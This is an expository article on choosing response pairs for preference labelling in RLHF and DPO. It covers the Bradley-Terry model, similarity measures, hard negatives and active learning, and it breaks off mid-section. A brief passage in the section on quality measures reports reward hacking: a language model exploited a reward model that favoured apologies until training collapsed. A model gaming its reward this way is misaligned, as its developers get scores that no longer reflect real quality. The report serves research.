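# Choosing similar or dissimilar response pairs for preference labelling: informativeness versus labelling error

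## How preference data are made, and where the choice of pair comes in

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes responses like the chosen one more likely and responses like the rejected one less likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT's success.

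Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can tell a better answer from a worse one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert points out in his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). He describes preference training as one of several stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers so that it replies to questions, then train it on preferences. The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems.

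### One prompt, followed through

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" The developer runs the model on it five times and gets five different responses, because the choice of words is partly random. Responses A and B both advise blotting the stain, rinsing with cold water and using a wool detergent, in nearly the same words, but B adds a warning not to rub. Response C recommends salt and soda water. Response D is a long bulleted list on stains in six kinds of fabric, with wool near the bottom. Response E recommends bleach, which would ruin the jumper.

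A person or program then picks two of the five responses. This response pair goes to a labeller. The labeller may be a contractor working from written instructions, a user of a chat product who is shown the two answers side by side, or another language model.

The resulting record contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Interfaces often collect more. A common one offers a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. But developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only its direction. The label records only which response in the pair the labeller preferred, so a chosen response may still be bad. If the pair is D and E, for example, the labeller will presumably choose D, although most readers would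 have preferred A.

### From labels to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

Competent people disagree about such pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, report that their trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The usual mathematical treatment therefore makes preference a matter of probability. It assumes that every response has some true quality, a number that nobody observes, and that labels are a noisy reflection of it. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the noise a particular shape:

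$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the quality of response $y$ as an answer to $x$. $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

Suppose that A has a quality of 1.5 and C a quality of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the probability that a labeller prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If B has a quality of 1.3, its gap to A is only 0.2, and the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is about 55%. If E has a quality of −1.5, its gap to A is 3, and about 95% of labels will favour A. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it. The formula has no term for wording, so A and B are nearly even only because their scores are close.

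Since nobody observes $r$, developers estimate it with a reward model. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust its parameters so as to minimise the following loss, averaged over all labelled pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

The subscript $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen response one unit below. In classic RLHF, the language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

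### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that one can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that, for any reward $r$, the language model that best balances reward against drift has a known form. It takes the probability that the reference model (the model before preference training) assigns to a response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Turning this relation around expresses the reward in terms of the language model:

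$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share it, so it cancels from the quality gap. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

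$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the fixed reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. The implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the score that a DPO-trained model in effect assigns to a response.

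With $\beta$ at 0.1, suppose training has made the chosen response 55 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response 400 times less probable. The natural logarithms of those ratios are about 4 and −6, so the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6. The gap is 1, and the model implies the same 73% preference as in the example of A and C. (Such factors are less extreme than they look. The probability of a response is a product over all its words or word pieces, and over a hundred of them a factor of 55 amounts to about 4% each.)

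DPO became the default in open models from late 2023. Among more recent models, Lambert lists Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolLM 3 from Hugging Face as using DPO, while NVIDIA's Nemotron models use reinforcement learning with a mix of human and AI feedback. Which method a developer uses matters little for the choice of pair, because reward modelling and DPO both use a labelled pair only through the difference between two scores. A label on A and E therefore gives no direct evidence about whether people prefer A to B.

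### Why someone has to choose

$K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six pairs, five give ten and nine give 36. Sampling another response takes a little computing time, but a human label costs a dollar or more in 2026, according to Lambert, and sometimes more than ten dollars per prompt. At one dollar a label, a developer with 100,000 prompts and five responses to each would pay $100,000 to label one pair per prompt and $1 million to label every pair.

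The DPO pipeline outlined by Rafailov and colleagues samples two responses per prompt and labels them, which leaves no choice of pair and amounts to picking one at random. Ouyang and colleagues instead asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once, which gave a comparison for every pair among them. The comparisons from one ranking were highly correlated. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all comparisons from a prompt together. This suggests that ten labels on one prompt are much less useful than ten labels spread over ten prompts, which is an argument for labelling few pairs per prompt and choosing them carefully.

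AI labels reduce the cost of labelling to less than a cent per label, by Lambert's estimate. He advises newcomers to try them first, though he expects larger projects to bring in human labels eventually. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have less noise but more systematic bias. Even when labels cost almost nothing, someone still has to decide which pairs to train on. UltraFeedback, the dataset that set off the wave of open DPO models, has 63,967 instructions with four responses each, and *VickreyFeedback* (2024) describes how the widely used two-response version was made. GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and the rejected one was drawn at random from the other three. This version therefore uses only one of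 the six possible pairs for each instruction.

Deliberate selection of pairs dates back to the start of RLHF with neural networks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports that the original 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues used several reward models to predict the outcome of each possible comparison, then sent labellers the comparisons on which the predictions differed most.

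A selection rule meant to save labels has to choose pairs before anyone labels them, so it needs a proxy for the true quality gap between the two responses. One possible proxy is disagreement among reward models. Another is the similarity of the two responses, which takes little computation because it requires no reward model.

### The trade-off in REAL

In *REAL* (2024, revised 2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues study whether labellers should be given similar or dissimilar pairs of responses. They generate or collect several responses per prompt, compute the embedding similarity of every pair (the cosine of the angle between the vectors by which a model represents the two responses), and send one pair per prompt to the labeller. In the jumper example, the choice is between a similar pair, A and B, and a dissimilar pair, A and E.

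They start from the hypothesis that a pair's value for training is connected to how similar its responses are. The trade-off they then describe combines three premises, each of which could be true or false without the others.

One premise is that close pairs locate the decision boundary more precisely. A decision boundary is the line where a classifier's output changes from one class to another, which here means from better responses to worse ones. When two examples fall on opposite sides, the boundary must run somewhere between them, so the closer they are, the more precisely they locate it. A label on A and E shows that people do not want their jumpers bleached, which the model may already have learned. A label on A and B addresses a finer question, whether people want the warning about rubbing. This premise concerns informativeness, or how much a label can be expected to reduce uncertainty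 about what people prefer. Zhang and colleagues write only that similar examples are "deemed to be more useful" for locating the boundary, and they cite no experiment for this at that point.

However, they also worry that similar responses "risk being non-representative outliers". If the closest pair for a prompt consists of two odd responses, the label on it may teach the model little about the responses it will usually produce. They call close pairs less informative for this reason, which is confusing next to the first premise, because the property at stake is representativeness, meaning how far the selected pairs resemble the prompts and responses that the trained model will encounter. A label can resolve a very uncertain comparison and still be of little use if such comparisons rarely arise. They cite no support for this premise either, and they present it only as a risk.

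The third premise is that people find close pairs harder to label correctly. Zhang and colleagues count a label as wrong when it contradicts what most people would prefer, so a labeller can make an error while sincerely reporting their own taste. This premise is older than the other two. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, noted that comparisons lack an unambiguous right answer, "especially for pairs of similar outputs". It added that such pairs played a large role in training because both responses came from the same model. That is still the usual arrangement, since developers prefer to collect labels on output from the model they are training or from closely related models. Lambert illustrates how noisy preference data can be with a screenshot in which ChatGPT offered him two answers with almost identical content.

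The Bradley-Terry model seems to support this last premise only partly. It predicts that 45% of individual labels will go against the majority at a quality gap of 0.2, and only 5% at a gap of 3. Labellers should therefore disagree more on near-ties, meaning pairs with a small quality gap, but a close pair need not be a near-tie. For example, changing "cold water" to "boiling water" in response A would leave the wording almost identical but make the advice much worse for the wool. Close pairs will attract more errors only if they tend to be near-ties or if labellers overlook small differences that matter.

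In the training runs that Zhang and colleagues report, distant pairs did better than close ones overall. But a training run measures only the net effect of all three premises, and a developer would want to know which one explains the result. If labelling error is the only problem with close pairs, having several people label each pair, or hiring more careful labellers, should recover their value. If the problem is that close pairs are unusual, better labels will not help. If close pairs are no more informative in the first place, neither remedy is worth paying for.

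## Four ways in which two responses can be similar

All three premises depend on what "similar" means. Researchers measure the similarity of two responses in at least four ways, by comparing their wording, the vectors a model uses to represent them, the probabilities a model assigns to them, or their quality. A pair can be nearly identical on one measure and very different on another, so evidence about one kind of similarity may not apply to the others.

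### Wording

The simplest measure is token-level edit distance. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write. The distance is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ tokens of one response and the first $j$ tokens of the other, a program can work it out step by step:

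$$d(i,j) = \min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c_{ij}\,\}$$

The three options are to delete a token, insert one, or match token $i$ with token $j$. Matching adds $c_{ij}$ to the distance, where $c_{ij}$ is 0 if the tokens are the same and 1 if they differ. The calculation starts from $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$. If each word is a token, "Rinse with cold water" and "Rinse gently with warm water" are two edits apart.

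In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) applied this measure to responses to the UltraFeedback prompts. When they sampled five responses from Llama 2 7B and paired the best-scoring with the worst-scoring one, the two were 427 edits apart on average. When one response came from Gemma 2 9B and the other from Mistral 7B, the average was 542. The raw count grows with length, and ten edits change much more of a 20-token answer than of a 500-token one. Dividing by the length of the longer response would correct for this. The measure also counts all edits equally, which is a more serious problem. Deleting "not" from "do not rub the stain" reverses the advice with one edit, while moving a paragraph from the start of an answer to its end can take twice as many edits as the paragraph has tokens and leave the advice unchanged.

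### Embedding

The measure in REAL uses the language model itself. At its last layer, the model produces a vector for each token, called a hidden state. Zhang and colleagues average these vectors over the $L$ tokens of a response and take the cosine of the angle between two such averages:

$$\mathbf{e}(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{h}_l, \qquad \cos(y_1,y_2) = \frac{\mathbf{e}(y_1)^{\top}\mathbf{e}(y_2)}{\lVert\mathbf{e}(y_1)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}(y_2)\rVert}$$

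A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Paraphrases should score high even if they share few words. But in a 400-token response, a single token contributes only one four-hundredth of the average, so a wrong digit may barely change it.

The cosine similarity of two responses' embeddings only partly matches how similar people find them. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked annotators to rate 90 pairs of responses to the same prompts for similarity of meaning and of form. The cosine had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave 0.606, and two simple measures of word overlap gave 0.538 and 0.525. The cosine's correlation with the form ratings was only 0.140, which is not statistically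 significant. The form ratings correlated with whether both responses used lists (0.590) and with how similar they were in length (0.412), neither of which was closely related to the cosine. In one pair with a cosine of 0.852, the responses differed so much in content, length and layout that annotators rated them 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

These cosines came from a model trained specifically to compare texts. Zhang and colleagues instead average the hidden states of ordinary language models, so the figures may not transfer exactly. Still, they make it risky to assume that people will struggle to tell apart two responses with similar embeddings.

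"Distant" is also relative, because even the most distant pair that a selection rule can find for a prompt will usually share a topic and much of their content. Across 18 models, Qiu and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 between two responses by the same model to the same prompt, and 0.82 between responses by different models. The average was about 0.1 for random pairs drawn across all prompts and models.

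Adapting an embedding can make its distances reflect preferences better. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) uses surveys in which people wrote an opinion and rated other statements from 0 to 6. After adaptation, the similarity between a person's opinion and a statement tracked the rating much better, with a correlation above 0.7 in one survey on abortion. However, the texts were opinions rather than model responses, and adaptation requires preference data, which a selection rule is supposed to reduce the need for.

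### Why REAL leaves out the prompt

Zhang and colleagues run each response through the model without its prompt because DPO changes the probability of a response given its prompt, which also changes the embedding of the two together. They compared six checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from a DPO run. For one Reddit post and its reply, the first 20 components of the joint embedding shifted clearly from checkpoint to checkpoint, while those of the reply alone changed only slightly. They also report that the distribution of cosine similarity across 20 response pairs did not change over the six checkpoints. They suggest that pretraining had already fixed how the model represents a response on its own. If so, a developer can select pairs once, before training.

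Some independent evidence supports half of this. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, embedded the same prompt and response together at four points during reinforcement learning and found that the hidden states differed significantly. They did not test the response alone, for which the evidence is thin, at 20 pairs. A selection rule also needs more than a stable distribution. It needs the same pair to remain the closest for each prompt, and pairs could swap places without changing the overall distribution.

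It is also unclear how much stability matters. A developer could compute every similarity once, using the starting model with the prompt included, and keep the results. The drift is a problem only if the selection has to reflect the model's current state.

Without the prompt, it is harder to tell which differences between two responses matter. If the prompt asks for one sentence, a two-sentence answer has failed, but without the prompt the second sentence looks harmless. "Wash it at 60 degrees" and "Wash it at 30 degrees" are both sensible advice for some garment, and a reader needs the question to know that the garment is a wool jumper. Short replies such as "Yes, both of them" mean little on their own.

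Including the prompt in the average would not solve this, because a model that reads from left to right produces the same hidden states for the prompt whichever response follows. With a 400-token prompt and 50-token responses, eight ninths of the vectors in each average would be identical, and the cosines of all pairs would move closer to 1. It may be better to let the model read the prompt but average only over the response tokens. The hidden states would then depend on the prompt, although they would presumably also drift more during training.

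### Probability

A third measure compares how likely the reference model is to produce each response:

$$\big|\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)\big|$$

Huang and Goyal found an average difference of 32 for the pairs sampled from Llama 2 7B, with that model as the reference, and 226 for the pairs from Gemma and Mistral. The difference depends on the reference model as well as the text. One set of Mistral pairs, with an average edit distance of 526, had an average difference of 159 under Llama 2 7B and 245 under Gemma 2B.

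Two equally probable responses can differ in content. For example, a recipe and a refusal can be equally likely replies to the same prompt. Probability also usually decreases as responses get longer.

This measure is easy to confuse with the gap in implicit reward, which compares the trained model with the reference model. As *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, the gap in implicit reward is zero for every pair when training starts, however much the two responses' probabilities differ. Huang and Goyal expect DPO to have more trouble telling two responses apart when their probabilities are nearly equal, but this does not follow from the loss.

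### Quality

The last measure is the quality gap, $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, which researchers calculate from a reward model's scores. Once a pair has a label, they usually subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, so the result is negative if the label and the reward model disagree. The average gap therefore depends on how the pairs are labelled. For Huang and Goyal's pairs of Gemma and Mistral responses, it was 0.0203 when the reward model decided which response counted as chosen, and 0.0102 when the Gemma response always did, although the texts were the same. Before labelling, only the absolute size of the gap is useful.

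The same gap can also mean different things for different reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.0203 would give the better response a 50.5% chance of winning, but more likely this reward model spreads its scores over a narrow range. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the accuracy of some preference models roughly follows the logistic function of the gap, and it uses the gap as a measure of uncertainty on that basis. For other reward models, a developer would first have to check what counts as a small gap.

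The larger problem is that reward models make mistakes. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares the labels in several preference datasets with the scores of a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. We can't tell from this comparison whether the label or the score was wrong in the rest. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model exploited this until training collapsed. With such a reward model, two responses may have very different scores only because one contains an apology.

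### Where the measures disagree

The four measures are related. In 500 response pairs, Qiu and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 between embedding similarity and measures of overlap in content and wording. These correlations make it reasonable to use one term for both kinds of closeness, so from here on a close pair is one whose responses are alike in wording or in embedding, and a distant pair is one whose responses are alike in neither. The term near-tie still refers to quality alone.

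Suppose the prompt is "When did people first land on the Moon, and how did they get there?" All four combinations are possible:

| | Small quality gap (near-tie) | Large quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Close pair | Two accurate 300-word accounts, identical except that one ends "the crew came home safely" and the other "the crew returned safely" | Two 300-word accounts, identical except that one dates the landing to 1969 and the other to 1959 |
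| Distant pair | An accurate timeline in bullet points and an equally accurate story in plain prose | An accurate timeline and an essay claiming that a film crew staged the landing in a studio |

The pair with the wrong date would be hard to find without a measure of quality. The edit distance is one or two tokens, and the cosine similarity is probably close to 1. The reference model's probabilities might help a little. If the model assigns 98% to "1969" and 0.01% to "1959", and the rest of the text is equally likely in both versions, the log probabilities differ by about 9, far below the average difference of 32 between Llama 2's own responses. The quality gap would make the pair stand out only if the reward model penalises the wrong date.

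Distant near-ties are probably common, because many visible differences have little to do with quality. Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs per dataset. Between 35% and 44% of the differences it named concerned features such as tone, humour or formality, which they consider irrelevant to the task. (Labellers may disagree. Someone who dislikes bullet points will not regard the two accurate accounts as equal.)

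Published terms can obscure the distinction. Zhang and colleagues call the closest pair for a prompt "hard" and the most distant one "easy", but they define both by cosine similarity alone. This makes the pair with the wrong date hard, although anyone who knows the date can label it at once. *ZEBRA* (Jung, Park and Jung, 2025) uses "similar" for models with similar benchmark results, which do not necessarily write alike. Responses from the most similar pair of models scored 0.46 on a measure of shared vocabulary that gives more weight to rare words, and those from the least similar pair scored 0.41.

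### Why close pairs are usually near-ties

Despite the exceptions, a randomly sampled close pair will probably be nearly tied in quality. Two responses that share most of their words also share most of their facts and advice. Sampled responses also differ mainly where the model gives several options substantial probability. A model that has learned the date of the Moon landing will give 1969 almost every time, and its answers will vary in incidental phrasing. Close pairs with a large quality gap should be more common where the model's probability is spread over different versions of a decisive detail, such as a digit in a long calculation. A developer who compares sampled close pairs with sampled distant ones is therefore probably also comparing small quality gaps with larger ones.

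There is also a geometrical reason. A reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of the components of a vector $\mathbf{h}$ that represents the prompt and response. The quality gap is then $\mathbf{w}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2)$, where $\mathbf{w}$ contains the weights. If both vectors have length $D$, it follows that

$$|r_1 - r_2| \;\le\; \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert \, D\sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_1,\mathbf{h}_2))}$$

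Huang and colleagues use a bound of this form to limit the error of a reward model. They state it for vectors of length at most $D$, but it requires equal lengths, since vectors of unequal length can point in the same direction and still be far apart. The square root is 1 at a cosine of 0.5, 0.45 at 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. Very close pairs therefore cannot have a large gap, while distant pairs can have a large gap or none, because $\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2$ may be at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$. The same is true of the implicit reward in the simplified setting that *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyses, where the gap is also a weighted sum of differences between the features of the two responses.

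The bound does not rule out the pair with the wrong date, because it applies to the reward model's own vectors, which training has shaped to separate good responses from bad ones. If the reward model penalises 1959 heavily, its vectors for the two accounts can be far apart even if the base model's averaged hidden states for them are almost the same.

Measurements also suggest that more similar responses have closer reward scores, but they do not establish how strong the link is. Huang and colleagues plotted hidden-state similarity against the difference in reward score for 300 pairs and describe the negative correlation as strong. They drew these pairs from a pool of 100 chosen and 100 rejected responses, so nearly all of them combined answers to different prompts. Preference labels compare only responses to the same prompt, so they do not determine how scores for different prompts relate.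 A selection rule relies instead on the correlation for pairs that share a prompt.

Two of their other observations are more relevant here. During reinforcement learning, the reward model often gave nearly identical scores to all responses to a prompt, especially late in training, when the responses had become more alike. They also sorted responses to the same prompts by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. The average similarity was 0.75 between two normal responses and 0.45 between a normal response and an exploitative one, so embedding distance did track a real, though fairly crude, difference in quality.

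## Informativeness: what a label on a close pair can teach

Sampled close pairs are usually near-ties, so a label on one might be informative either because the two responses are alike or because neither is clearly better. Research on choosing training examples supports the second reason much better than the first.

### The decision-boundary argument, step by step

The argument that close examples locate a boundary more precisely comes from classification. If a program has to learn the highest temperature at which wool is safe to wash, examples showing that 30 degrees is safe and 60 is not narrow the limit to a 30-degree range, while examples showing that 40 is safe and 42 is not narrow it to a 2-degree range.

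This works because each temperature has its own label and the two labels differ. But a preference label on responses A and B records only which is better, so both may be good, and the line between good and bad need not fall between them.

There is still a boundary, but it divides pairs instead of responses. Suppose again that a reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$. A pair with the feature difference $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2$ has a quality gap of $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$. The first response is better if the gap is positive and worse if it is negative, so the boundary is the set of differences where the gap is zero.

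In these terms, a close pair has a short $\mathbf{z}$. Halving $\mathbf{z}$ does not change the sign of $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$, so if labellers made no errors, a close pair and a distant pair that differ in the same direction would give exactly the same information about the weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers do make errors, and halving $\mathbf{z}$ also halves the quality gap, which moves the probability of a correct label closer to 1/2. So closeness has no advantage of its own in this simple setting. A pair can be valuable because its responses differ in a direction whose effect on quality is still uncertain.

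### Hard negatives

The best evidence that close examples help comes from contrastive learning, a way of training a model to represent images or sentences as vectors without human labels. For each item, called the anchor, training pulls its vector towards that of a "positive", usually an altered copy of the same photo. It pushes the vector away from those of several "negatives", usually other photos drawn at random. The loss is

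$$-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)}}{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)} + \sum_{i} e^{f(x)^{\top}f(x_i^-)}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of the anchor, $f(x^+)$ that of the positive and $f(x_i^-)$ that of the $i$-th negative. A negative whose product with the anchor is 2 adds 7.4 to the sum in the denominator, while one whose product is −2 adds only 0.14. Training therefore learns very little from negatives that are already far away.

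Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, gave more weight to negatives near the anchor, in proportion to $e^{\beta f(x)^{\top}f(x^-)}$. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives random negatives, and raising it gives harder ones. On the STL10 image dataset, accuracy was up to 7.3 percentage points higher than with SimCLR, a standard method that uses random negatives. Training needed only 60 passes through the data to match what SimCLR achieved in 400. The accuracy gain was 3 points on CIFAR-100 and slight on CIFAR-10, where it disappeared when each anchor had many negatives.

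However, a negative is useful only if it belongs to a different class from the anchor. With ten equally common classes, a random negative has a 10% chance of sharing the anchor's class, in which case training might push two photos of horses apart. In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) estimated how much these false negatives add to the loss and subtracted that amount, which improved accuracy on STL10 by 4.26 points.

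Harder negatives make this problem worse, because the items nearest to an anchor are also the most likely to share its class. Robinson and colleagues included a similar correction, but it was approximate, and raising $\beta$ did not always help on images. When they used class labels to choose the positives, which improved the correction, accuracy rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. This suggests that false negatives had limited the benefit of hard negatives.

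In preference data, a close pair with a large quality gap is the counterpart of a hard negative. The two accounts of the Moon landing that differ only in the date are an example. A close near-tie is more like a false negative, because training on its label pushes apart two responses that readers value equally. Embedding similarity cannot distinguish the two kinds, and most sampled close pairs are near-ties, so the results on hard negatives do not justify always labelling the closest pair.

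### Uncertainty sampling

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label, usually based on the labels it already has. The best-known rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples for which the current model's prediction is closest to 50%. When there is a single threshold to find and no labelling errors, each label halves the range where it could be, so ten labels are enough to find it among 1,024 possible positions.

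Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rule picks pairs that the reward model scores nearly equally, however similar or different their wording. A pair of an accurate timeline and an equally accurate story is therefore as good a choice as two near-copies of the story.

The rule also fails when two responses are identical. They always get the same score, so the model predicts exactly 50% and the rule puts them at the top of the list, even though labelling them would provide no information. A prediction of 50% can mean that the model lacks evidence about what people prefer or that people have no preference, and the rule doesn't distinguish between these cases.

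### Labelling the pairs whose sign is unsettled

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) make a stronger case for near-ties that avoids part of this problem. They assume a fixed pool of response pairs and a developer who wants the reward model to predict the better response in each pair. The labels collected so far give each pair an estimated quality gap and a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the model can already predict the better response with confidence, and narrowing the interval will not change that prediction. Only pairs whose interval includes zero still need more evidence.

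An invented example shows how this changes the choice:

| | Estimated gap | Half-width of interval | Interval | Half-width minus estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Pair 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pair 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.03 |

A rule that picks the widest interval would label pair 1, although the sign of its gap is already settled. Uncertainty sampling would label pair 3, because its estimated gap is the smallest. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm would label pair 2, which has the largest value in the last column. This value is the distance by which the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero.

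Their other algorithm plans many labels at once. If $\lambda$ is the share of labels that goes to each pair, the ideal shares are

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda} \max_{\mathbf{z}} \frac{\sqrt{\mathbf{z}^{\top} H(\lambda)^{-1} \mathbf{z}}}{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}|}, \qquad H(\lambda) = \sum_{\mathbf{z}} \lambda_{\mathbf{z}}\, p_{\mathbf{z}}(1-p_{\mathbf{z}})\, \mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^{\top}$$

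Here $p_{\mathbf{z}}$ is the probability that the first response wins, and $H$ measures how much information the labels give about the weights. The numerator is proportional to the standard error of a pair's estimated gap, and the denominator is the size of its true gap. The plan therefore reduces the standard error most for pairs where it is large relative to the gap. The true gaps are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it removes settled pairs and recalculates the shares with new estimates.

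Older criteria, such as G-optimal and D-optimal design, have no such denominator. G-optimal design minimises the largest standard error over all pairs. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $H$, which minimises the volume of the region where the weights could plausibly lie. Both reduce uncertainty even where it no longer affects which response the model predicts to be better.

Zhao and Jun show how large the difference can be with $d$ pairs that each depend on a separate feature. One pair has a small gap $\varepsilon$, and the rest have a gap of 1. A greedy rule based on G-optimal design spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun's own greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs once it has settled them, and needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, these expressions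 come to 10,000 and 200, although the omitted constants would change the actual numbers.

They tested their greedy rule on real data from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They took features from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, without changing it, and trained only the final weights of the reward model, choosing pairs to label in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately with their rule than with random selection, uncertainty sampling or three other rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to their rule.

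They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The responses picked with their method got higher average scores from two larger reward models than those picked with any of the five alternatives. But some of the confidence intervals for these improvements included zero, and the advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

### Why this is a case for near-ties and not for close pairs

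Among unsettled pairs that differ in the same direction, Zhao and Jun's rule always picks the most distant one, because both the half-width of the interval and the estimated gap are proportional to the length of $\mathbf{z}$. If one difference is ten times as long as another, its value in the last column is also ten times as large. Two identical responses have a value of zero, so they do not go to the top of the list as they do under uncertainty sampling.

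Their experiment with artificial data shows how a rule without this protection can fail. They created 100 pairs with 15 features, of which 60 had large gaps and long feature differences. The other 40 were close near-ties, with feature differences 0.15 times as long and gaps of only about 0.045 to 0.09. Apart from the gap itself, these 40 all differed in a single direction. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on them and learned little about the other directions. At both about 10,000 and about 20,000 labels, it had settled the sign of far fewer pairs than any other method, and Zhao and Jun's planning algorithm had settled the most. They designed the data to produce this failure, so the experiment shows that it is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

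A developer may also reject the aim of predicting every sign. Finding the better response in a pair with 95% confidence, using labels on that pair alone, takes about 14 labels at a gap of 1 and about 1,500 at a gap of 0.1, if the observed split matches the true probability. But choosing the worse response in the second pair would hardly matter to a user. In reply to a related point, Zhao and Jun say that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, including the second and third best. This is reasonable when the differences are noticeable, but their objective weights every sign equally, however small the gap.

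### How much one label can teach

Fisher information is a more exact measure of how informative a label is. It measures how strongly the probability of the labels depends on the unknown weights, and with many labels its inverse approximates the variance of the estimated weights. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use it to choose response pairs.

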